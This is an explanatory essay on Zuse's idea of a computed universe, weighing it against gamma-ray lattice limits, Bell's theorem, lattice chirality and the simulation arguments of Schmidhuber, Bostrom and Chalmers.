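| Lag, as a fraction of $c$ | Cao and colleagues | Largest spacing | Xi and Shu | Largest spacing |
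|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $ka$ | $1.0 \times 10^{20}$ GeV | $2 \times 10^{-36}$ m | $5.4 \times 10^{19}$ GeV | $4 \times 10^{-36}$ m |
| Quadratic, $(ka)^2/8$ | $6.9 \times 10^{11}$ GeV | $1 \times 10^{-27}$ m | $1.0 \times 10^{13}$ GeV | $7 \times 10^{-29}$ m |

The quadratic spacings are calculated as if the burst lay along a grid axis, and the limit could be up to 1.7 times looser in other directions.

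Many physicists expect space to change its character around the Planck length, $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ m. A grid that fine is already ruled out if it causes a linear lag of this size. If the lag is quadratic, the grid spacing could still be about four million times the Planck length. With a quadratic lag and a spacing of exactly the Planck length, a 7 TeV photon from this burst would arrive only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) late, which no telescope could detect.

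*The 300 TeV photon from GRB 221009A* (2025) examines whether a photon recorded more than an hour after the same burst began could be a sign of a non-linear violation. The evidence is weak because it rests on a single photon, which may not have come from the burst.

### Why a finer grid may not be enough

The gamma-ray limits don't account for light's interactions with quantum fluctuations. In quantum field theory, particles constantly interact with short-lived fluctuations of every energy up to the maximum the grid allows, and at the top of that range the violation of Lorentz invariance is large. In *Lorentz invariance and quantum gravity* (2004), John Collins and colleagues argued that these interactions also produce a violation at everyday energies. Different kinds of particle would then have top speeds that differ by around one per cent, however fine the grid. Beane and colleagues cite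 experimental limits of $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-22}$ on such differences.

Such a model can avoid this problem only if its constants are chosen so that the effects cancel to some twenty decimal places. This objection is more serious than the missing delays because making the cells smaller doesn't answer it. It also applies to quantum models if they have a state of rest and interacting particles.

Beane and colleagues replied that the problem doesn't arise in ordinary lattice calculations. These treat time as a fourth direction of space, and the symmetry of the four-dimensional grid protects the speeds. But such a calculation doesn't step from one moment to the next, as an automaton must, so Zuse can't use this reply.

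A more radical answer is to drop the regular grid. In causal set theory, spacetime consists of points scattered at random, together with a record of which points can influence which. A random scatter has no axes and, on average, looks the same to every moving observer. *Lorentz Invariance Violation and its Role in Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, a 2006 follow-up by Collins, Perez and Sudarsky, lists random lattices and causal sets as ways to avoid the problem with regular lattices. The drawback is that each point in an endless scatter has infinitely many direct neighbours, spread out along the paths that light could take, whereas Zuse's universe was a simple machine because each cell had only a few.

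### Quantum cellular automata

Another approach keeps the grid but makes the cells quantum. Each cell can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. A fixed, reversible rule updates the whole grid in steps.

The simplest example is a particle on a line that moves one cell left or right at each step. The rule also mixes the two directions by an angle $\theta$, so a right-moving particle partly becomes a left-moving one. If distances are in cells and times in steps, its waves obey

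$$\cos\omega = \cos\theta\,\cos k$$

For long waves and a small $\theta$, this becomes $\omega^2 \approx k^2 + \theta^2$, which is Einstein's relation between energy, momentum and mass, with $\theta$ as the mass. In the same limit, the rule becomes the Dirac equation, which describes electrons. If $\theta = 0$, then $\omega = k$ exactly, so there is no lag at any wavelength.

The lag returns in three dimensions. *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (Mlodinow and Brun, 2025) studies a quantum automaton that reproduces the behaviour of light at long wavelengths. In this model, light travels at exactly $c$ along the axes, but high-energy light is slightly too fast or too slow in other directions. The effect is linear, so the gamma-ray limits are strict. Mlodinow and Brun put the spacing below $5.8 \times 10^{-36}$ m. Their average over directions must contain an error,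 because the factor they use (0.346) is larger than the maximum of the quantity being averaged (0.19). With the correct average of about 0.1, the limit is about $2 \times 10^{-35}$ m, close to the Planck length.

A burst might also lie in a direction where the effect vanishes, so one burst can't settle the matter. Laboratory comparisons of the speed of light in different directions avoid this problem, but their limits are about ten orders of magnitude weaker because they use light of much lower energy. The model covers only free particles in flat space, so it doesn't include gravity. It also has no interactions, so it hasn't yet been tested against Collins's argument.

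### Correlations between distant particles

Quantum cells are also the obvious answer to the third conflict, which rules out Zuse's model as he left it. Suppose a source sends one particle to each of two distant laboratories. An experimenter in each laboratory chooses one of two measurements, and every result is $+1$ or $-1$. Call the possible results $A_0$ and $A_1$ in the first laboratory and $B_0$ and $B_1$ in the second.

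A local hidden variable is an unobserved property, carried by a particle or its surroundings, that fixes the results without influence from far away. If such a property exists, all four values are fixed for each pair of particles. Consider the combination

$$S = A_0B_0 + A_0B_1 + A_1B_0 - A_1B_1 = A_0(B_0 + B_1) + A_1(B_0 - B_1)$$

$B_0$ and $B_1$ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is $+2$ or $-2$. Each pair therefore gives $S = +2$ or $-2$, and the average over many pairs can't exceed 2. This is the CHSH version of a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. Quantum theory predicts averages of up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

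In 2015 Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft measured $2.42 \pm 0.20$ with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 km apart. The laboratories were too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to pass between them during a measurement, and the team counted every trial, so undetected particles couldn't bias the result. They ran only 245 trials, but later experiments found the same violation of Bell's inequality with far more data.

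Zuse thought his chess-bishop effect could explain such correlations, since whether two digital particles react depends on how each is placed on the grid. In 1994 he suggested that twin particles start with the same placement and keep it however far apart they travel, so that the correlations "easily can be understood". He argued that this placement was not a hidden parameter, because the particle's pattern stays the same and only its position on the grid varies.

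Shared placement is still a local hidden variable by Bell's definition. His proof covers any property that is fixed at the source and acts locally, whether it belongs to the particle or to its position. Shared placement can explain why twin particles always give matching results when both laboratories make the same measurement, but not how strongly the results agree when the measurements differ. For electron spins measured at 45 degrees to each other, the quantum correlation has a strength of 0.71, while a simple classical model gives 0.5. Four such terms add up to 2.83 for the quantum correlation and 2 for the classical model.

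Zuse allowed cells to switch faster than any particle moves, so they might pass hidden influences to each other faster than light. But in 2012 Jean-Daniel Bancal and colleagues proved that if such influences had any finite speed and still reproduced all quantum predictions, people could use them to send messages faster than light. Zuse wanted to exclude such messages.

### Determinism as a way out

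Bell's proof also assumes that the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden variable. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who has developed a cellular automaton theory of quantum mechanics, rejects this assumption. In a deterministic universe, the same early state fixes both the particles and the experimenters' choices, so the two may be correlated. Such a correlation would reconcile Zuse's account with Bell's theorem, and it is consistent with Zuse's determinism.

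Determinism alone doesn't make the choice of measurements correlate with the particles being measured. The digits of $\pi$ are fully determined, and nobody expects them to match a particle's position. For 't Hooft's explanation to work, the initial state of the universe would have to be arranged so that every method of choosing measurements is correlated with the particles in exactly the right way. In 2018 physicists used light from two distant quasars to choose the measurements and still found the quantum result, so any common cause would have had to act at least 7.8 billion years ago. If such arrangements were normal, a randomised medical trial would prove nothing either, since the coin tosses might be correlated with the patients' health. 't Hooft's explanation is logically possible, but it requires assuming far more than it explains.

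### From classical to quantum computers

At the 1981 MIT conference, Richard Feynman argued that a local classical computer cannot reproduce the results of quantum mechanics. In his example, such a machine can make two photons agree in at most two thirds of cases, whereas real photons agree in three quarters. He concluded that imitating nature would take a computer made of quantum parts. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, Lloyd (2013) similarly rejected the idea, held by Zuse, Fredkin and Wolfram, that the universe is a classical cellular automaton, but concluded that a quantum cellular automaton is consistent with all current observations.

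Lloyd's second argument is about efficiency. A classical description of $N$ quantum spins needs about $2^N$ numbers, so describing 300 spins takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A classical simulation would therefore need enormous computing resources, but this doesn't make it impossible.

Bell's theorem doesn't rule out a computer outside our universe. A program running in Fredkin's "Other", which has no counterpart in Zuse's model, could read both measurement choices before producing either result, because distance in our space wouldn't limit it.

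Replacing the grid with a network doesn't solve the problem. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suggested that hidden long-range threads in the network connect the particles. For relativity, he also needed the order of updates to make no difference to events. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in a 2002 review that the threads can't help under that condition. One could update the first laboratory before the measurement in the second was chosen, so the first result can't depend on that choice. Likewise, the second result can't depend on the choice made in the first laboratory, so $S$ is again at most 2.

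Wolfram later answered, in his 2020 Physics Project, that every possible update happens and history branches. Aaronson's proof doesn't apply to this model because it assumed a single history. But Wolfram then has to show why observers find results with the frequencies that quantum theory predicts, which is the hard part of any theory with branching histories.

### Particles with one handedness

The fourth conflict remains even if the cells are quantum. A massless particle is right-handed if it spins clockwise as seen from behind, and left-handed if it spins the other way. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles of matter. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, includes this asymmetry, so it is called chiral.

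In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved a theorem that makes it hard to describe the weak force on a lattice. *Symmetric mass generation and the Nielsen-Ninomiya theorem* (2026) states that, under the theorem's reasonable assumptions, every right-handed massless fermion (a matter particle such as an electron or quark) on a lattice has a left-handed partner with the same conserved charges. The weak force would then act on both, but in nature it acts only on left-handed fermions.

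The reason is easiest to see in one dimension, where the direction of motion corresponds to handedness. On a lattice with spacing $a$, waves with wavenumbers $k$ and $k + 2\pi/a$ have the same values at every point, so the energy must repeat with period $2\pi/a$. A right-moving particle corresponds to a place where the energy rises through zero as $k$ increases. A smooth periodic curve that rises through zero must also fall through zero somewhere, and there it describes a left-moving particle. For example, $E = (\hbar c/a)\sin ka$ rises through zero at $k = 0$ and falls through it at $k = \pi/a$.

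The proof assumes continuous time. In an automaton with time steps, energy also repeats, so the curve need not come back down. For example, a row of cells that pass their states to the right has no left-movers. This avoids the proof's conclusion, but in a model far simpler than one with three dimensions and the forces of the Standard Model.

For the strong force, physicists can make the unwanted partners so heavy that their effects can't be seen. The usual ways of doing this break the symmetry that the weak force depends on. One current approach, symmetric mass generation, adds a powerful interaction designed to make only the right-handed particles heavy while preserving the symmetry, and then introduces the weak force.

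Another approach has now succeeded. Around 1999 Martin Lüscher found a lattice version of chiral theories with the simplest kind of force, similar to electromagnetism. In October 2026 Craig extended it to the weak force, with the help of AI, in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). The physicist Edward Witten writes in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) that the construction is general enough to include the Standard Model, but that a consistent theory must also allow for gravity. According to *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (2026), nobody has yet run a lattice simulation of any chiral theory that preserves the symmetry exactly.

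Craig's result removes what had looked like a possible proof that the known particles can't be described on a lattice. It supports Zuse's idea less, because it defines a quantum theory by averaging over all possible histories of the fields and gives no rule for cells to compute their next states.

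## Whether the simulation argument depends on Zuse's idea

Summaries of Zuse's book often give his view the modern names "digital physics" and "pancomputationalism", the view that everything that happens in nature is computation. Both names fit, and *Alan Turing's Legacy* calls Zuse the first pancomputationalist. Summaries often also call his view "the simulation hypothesis", which is inaccurate because that hypothesis requires a maker and Zuse's universe has no programmer. The simulation argument, which Nick Bostrom published in 2003, could still depend on Zuse's idea as a premise.

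### A programmer who runs everything

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a computed universe with a maker before Bostrom did. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagined a "Great Programmer" who wrote a single program that runs all computable universes. Like Zuse, he assumed that time advances in steps and that a finite number of bits describes the universe at each step, but he did not assume a grid.

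The program lists all programs in order and divides its computing steps among them. Program 1 gets every second step (1, 3, 5 and so on), program 2 gets every second remaining step (2, 6, 10), and program 3 gets every second step still left (4, 12, 20). Program 10 gets only one step in 1,024, but it always gets another, and any creatures inside it can't notice the wait. If our universe is computable, this procedure computes it, along with every other computable universe.

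Schmidhuber pointed out that running everything takes less information than running one particular universe. The instruction to run everything is short, while most individual histories have no description much shorter than the history itself. To say which universe we probably live in, he imagined someone typing programs at random with three symbols. A program $p$ with $|p|$ symbols then has probability $(1/3)^{|p|}$, and the probability of a history $s$ is the sum over all programs that compute it and halt:

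$$P(s) = \sum_{p \text{ computes } s} \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{|p|}$$

A program ten symbols shorter than another is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as likely. Schmidhuber concluded that our universe probably runs on a short program, so we can hope it will stay regular. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) he preferred a distribution that makes slow programs less likely, as well as long ones. It implies that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program produces. He admitted there was no evidence of such a pattern, and thought this might be because few people had looked.

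Schmidhuber's 1997 paper doesn't mention Zuse. He later added a note to its web page crediting Zuse as the first to suggest seriously that a grid of computers or a cellular automaton computes the universe. The note also says that neither Zuse nor Fredkin talked about computing *all* universes. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber explicitly adopted "Zuse's thesis".

Schmidhuber also claimed that we already know our universe's algorithm, which is the one that runs every possible program. In an email exchange in November 2002, the programmer Hal Finney objected that this was misleading, because running every program doesn't show which one is ours. Schmidhuber agreed and changed his wording.

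### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, compared numbers of people, not lengths of programs. He called a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws and available resources allow. An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

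1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument assumes substrate independence, meaning that a mind can run on any suitable hardware, not only a biological brain. Bostrom needed only a modest version, in which a computer would have experiences if it copied the brain's computations in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. He took this as given. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can reject this assumption, and the argument with it.

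The rest is arithmetic. Suppose $M$ civilisations reach our level, each with $H$ people before any posthuman stage, which makes $MH$ unsimulated people. Let $p$ be the share of civilisations that reach the needed technology, $q$ the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and $N$ the average number that each of these runs. If every simulation also contains $H$ people, there are $MpqNH$ simulated people. $M$ and $H$ cancel, so the simulated share of all people is

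$$f = \frac{pqN}{pqN + 1}$$

With $p = q = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, $pqN$ is 100 and $f$ is 100/101, or about 0.99. So 99% of people live in a simulation even though only one civilisation in ten thousand runs them. For the share to be 1% with the same $N$, only one civilisation in a hundred million could run them. Since Bostrom expected $N$ to be enormous, $f$ can be small only if $p$ or $q$ is almost zero, which gives the first two propositions.

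The formula has a gap, because civilisations that never become posthuman might last much longer and have many more people. If a simulated history had only a thousandth of the average real population, $f$ in the example would drop to about 0.09. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch in 2011, one version of which assumes that the difference in population is not astronomically large.

Bostrom uses an indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to what each of us should believe. If a fraction $x$ of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we belong to, our confidence that we are simulated should be $x$. He compared this to a stretch of DNA that $x$% of people carry without any noticeable effect. Before being tested, you should put your chance of carrying it at $x$%. The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts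 the argument up to this step but rejects the principle, according to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated reading list.

One can accept the simulation argument and still reject the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" there but no number. In 2003 he suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the argument's three propositions.

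The formula does not refer to cells, bits or the structure of space. Physics affects the result through $N$, which depends on how much computing a simulation takes and how much is available.

### Simulating minds instead of the universe

Bostrom estimated the computation needed for an ancestor simulation by assuming that a human brain performs $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. He multiplied this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds per year. He gave the total as $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$ operations, but the product is about $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because he estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second. Even at the higher estimate, it could simulate every human mind in history in about 15 millionths of a second.

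Zuse's universe would be far more expensive. He estimated $10^{123}$ cells and $10^{41}$ ticks, so running it up to the present takes $10^{164}$ updates of single cells:

| What the computer does | Operations |
|---|---|
| Simulate one brain for a second | $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Simulate all human minds so far | $10^{34}$ to $10^{37}$ |
| Run Zuse's universe up to now | $10^{164}$ |

At $10^{42}$ operations per second, the last task would take $10^{122}$ seconds. Bostrom called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics.

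His simulators instead save computation by leaving out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and storing distant stars in compressed form. They fill in microscopic detail only when someone is about to look, which they can foresee because they have access to every simulated brain. Computers are an exception and may need continuous simulation down to their logic elements, since people can check their results. If someone notices an inconsistency, the simulators edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and try again.

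Keeping all this consistent across every instrument and record might take a lot of computation, and Bostrom gave no separate figure for it. In the FAQ he leaves the job to superintelligent AI, which would invent details as required. This makes his estimate of the computing power needed less certain than it looks, and his simulation even less like Zuse's model, in which every cell updates at every step whether or not anyone is looking. Discussing the cosmic-ray test of Beane and colleagues, Bostrom calls a uniform grid covering the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate".

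### Whether Bostrom drew on Zuse

Bostrom's 2003 paper does not mention Zuse, Fredkin, Wolfram or Schmidhuber in its text, notes or acknowledgements, and neither does the FAQ. The reading list on his website includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, the physicist Frank Tipler and Daniel Galouye's 1964 novel *Simulacron-3*, but not Zuse.

In the FAQ, Bostrom says the idea came from his research interests in how to reason about one's own place among many observers (the subject of his doctoral work) and in the long-term future of technology. He tried a rough version on colleagues during coffee breaks, then worked out the argument's structure one evening on the way to the gym and during his workout.

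Bostrom may still have come across digital physics. In 2000 Schmidhuber cited Bostrom's doctoral thesis and listed him among the people connected with an internet mailing list on theories of all possible universes. But someone who knew that list might not have known of Zuse. Finney, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on his paper, told Schmidhuber in 2002 that he had never heard of Zuse. There is no sign that Zuse influenced the simulation argument.

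### Computed worlds and created worlds

The philosopher David Chalmers separated the two ideas in the same year. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, analysed the claim that we have always been in something like the computer-generated world of the film *The Matrix*. He broke it down into three hypotheses:

- **Computational:** computation underlies the processes of physics.
- **Creation:** beings outside physical space and time created it and everything in it.
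- **Mind-Body:** our minds are also outside physical space and time, and exchange signals with it.

For the Matrix, Chalmers also required that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world. He named Fredkin and Wolfram as taking the Computational Hypothesis seriously, and Zuse's Calculating Space did so earlier. The Mind-Body Hypothesis fits the film, whose hero has a real brain connected to a simulated city, but not Bostrom's ancestor simulations, where the brains are part of the program.

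The Computational and Creation Hypotheses can be true or false independently, as these examples show:

| | Somebody made the world | Nobody made the world |
|---|---|---|
| Physics is a computation | Schmidhuber's universes | Calculating Space |
| Physics is not a computation | A universe that engineers start in a laboratory | The continuous universe of classical physics |

A computed universe needs no maker. Wolfram chose not to assume one, and Max Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) describes Lloyd's universe as a quantum computer that nobody designed. Fredkin placed his computer in "Other", outside our universe, but that location doesn't settle whether anyone built it.

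Simulators could live in a continuous universe. Voltages in an ordinary computer can take any value within a range, and its circuits treat a low voltage as 0 and a high one as 1. Such computers work even if space and time are perfectly smooth, as existing physics assumes. The people in the simulation would then live in a computed world inside a larger world that is not a computation.

Even inside the simulation, Zuse's account would be only partly right. Chalmers's Matrix can keep track of every particle, so that each electron consists of computations at a deeper level. Bostrom's version, which needs less computing power, produces what people observe without running the physics they infer from it, so no computation corresponds to an electron deep in the Earth's interior.

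This also complicates Chalmers's best-known conclusion, that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real. He defends it in his book *Reality+* (2022) and restates it in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a table made of bits is still a table, just as tables were still real after we learned they are made of atoms. This is persuasive if the simulation includes the table's atoms, but less clearly so if it calculates only how the table looks and feels.

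### What Zuse's idea would add

If Zuse were right, another computer could in principle reproduce our physics exactly. Given the rule, the starting state and enough memory, it would go through the same states as the universe. If physical quantities instead have infinitely many decimal places, a digital simulation can only approximate them, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow quickly.

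Tipler's version of the simulation idea requires an exact simulation. As *Universe creation on a computer* describes it, he imagined a computer in another universe running a perfect simulation of ours that represents every property of everything in it. In Bostrom's version, the simulated history only has to look right to the people inside, and it needn't match any real history.

Zuse's idea would also give substrate independence some support. If the universe is a computation, our brains are patterns in it, so at least one computation produces conscious minds. But it doesn't follow that a coarser copy of a brain, which reproduces the synapses but not the computation's underlying cells, would be conscious too.

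### The energy objection

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued in 2025 that it is nearly impossible for us to live in a simulation, because processing information takes energy. He considered simulations of the entire visible universe, of the Earth alone, and of the Earth at a lower resolution that would still agree with observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found that each would require a physically impossible or astronomically large amount of energy or power if the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours.

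Bostrom replies in the FAQ that critics such as Vazza miss the point by assuming a fully comprehensive simulation. Vazza also considered simulating only the Earth at reduced detail, so this isn't quite fair to him. But even his least demanding case simulates physics throughout the planet, whereas Bostrom's simulators could skip the neutrinos and make up the detector readings.

Bostrom also suggests that the simulators' universe might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. This reply defends the simulation hypothesis but not his argument for it, which estimates $N$ from the computers that our physics allows. If our physics ruled out even the simulations that need less computing, we would have no reason to expect a large $N$. Vazza's calculation doesn't show that, so it counts strongly against full simulations like Tipler's but only weakly against Bostrom's. It doesn't affect Zuse's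 idea, because his universe doesn't run on an outside machine that would need power.

### The undecidability objection

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe can't be a simulation, because every simulation is an algorithm and no algorithm can capture all of reality. They infer this limit on algorithms from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list, and that is rich enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They expect a final theory of physics to be a system of this kind.

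The inference fails because running a system is different from proving everything about it. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on their paper, draws this distinction in its title. Rule 110, for example, is universal, so no program can tell for every starting row and every pattern whether the pattern will ever appear. Yet a laptop can calculate any later row by looking up each cell in a table with eight entries. A universe running on such a rule could take each step without answering the undecidable questions about its own future.

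This objection denies that physics is computable, so it applies to Zuse's idea as much as to simulations. It would succeed if someone found a physical process whose results no algorithm could produce. Even then, Bostrom's simulators could imitate what people see of the process, or build machines that use it. Such a process would threaten his argument only if the brain relied on it, as the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed, because copying the brain's computations would then not be enough to copy a mind.

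### Universes that simulate themselves

Another common objection is that no universe can contain a complete simulation of itself, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which would be running a simulation that included the computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) makes the related point that each simulation takes its computing power from the level above, so worlds further down must be simpler or contain less.

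David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has shown that the regress is not a contradiction. He used a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, which implies that a program can obtain its own complete text and calculate with it. Wolpert proved that if physics is computable and a universe can contain a universal computer, it is mathematically possible that we are in a simulation that we are running. There would then be two identical versions of us, and he considers it meaningless to ask which of them is really us.

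Wolpert's proof requires a computer with unlimited memory. In Zuse's finite universe, any computer has fewer bits than the universe as a whole, so it can't have a different state for every state the universe might be in. The result therefore doesn't apply to that universe, although it relies on something close to Zuse's main assumption, that physics is computable.

Bostrom's argument depends on neither the assumption nor the result. The simulations he describes are much smaller than the universe that contains them. He accepts that simulations within simulations might require too much computing power, and suggests that the simulators could then shut down a simulated civilisation once it begins to use too much.
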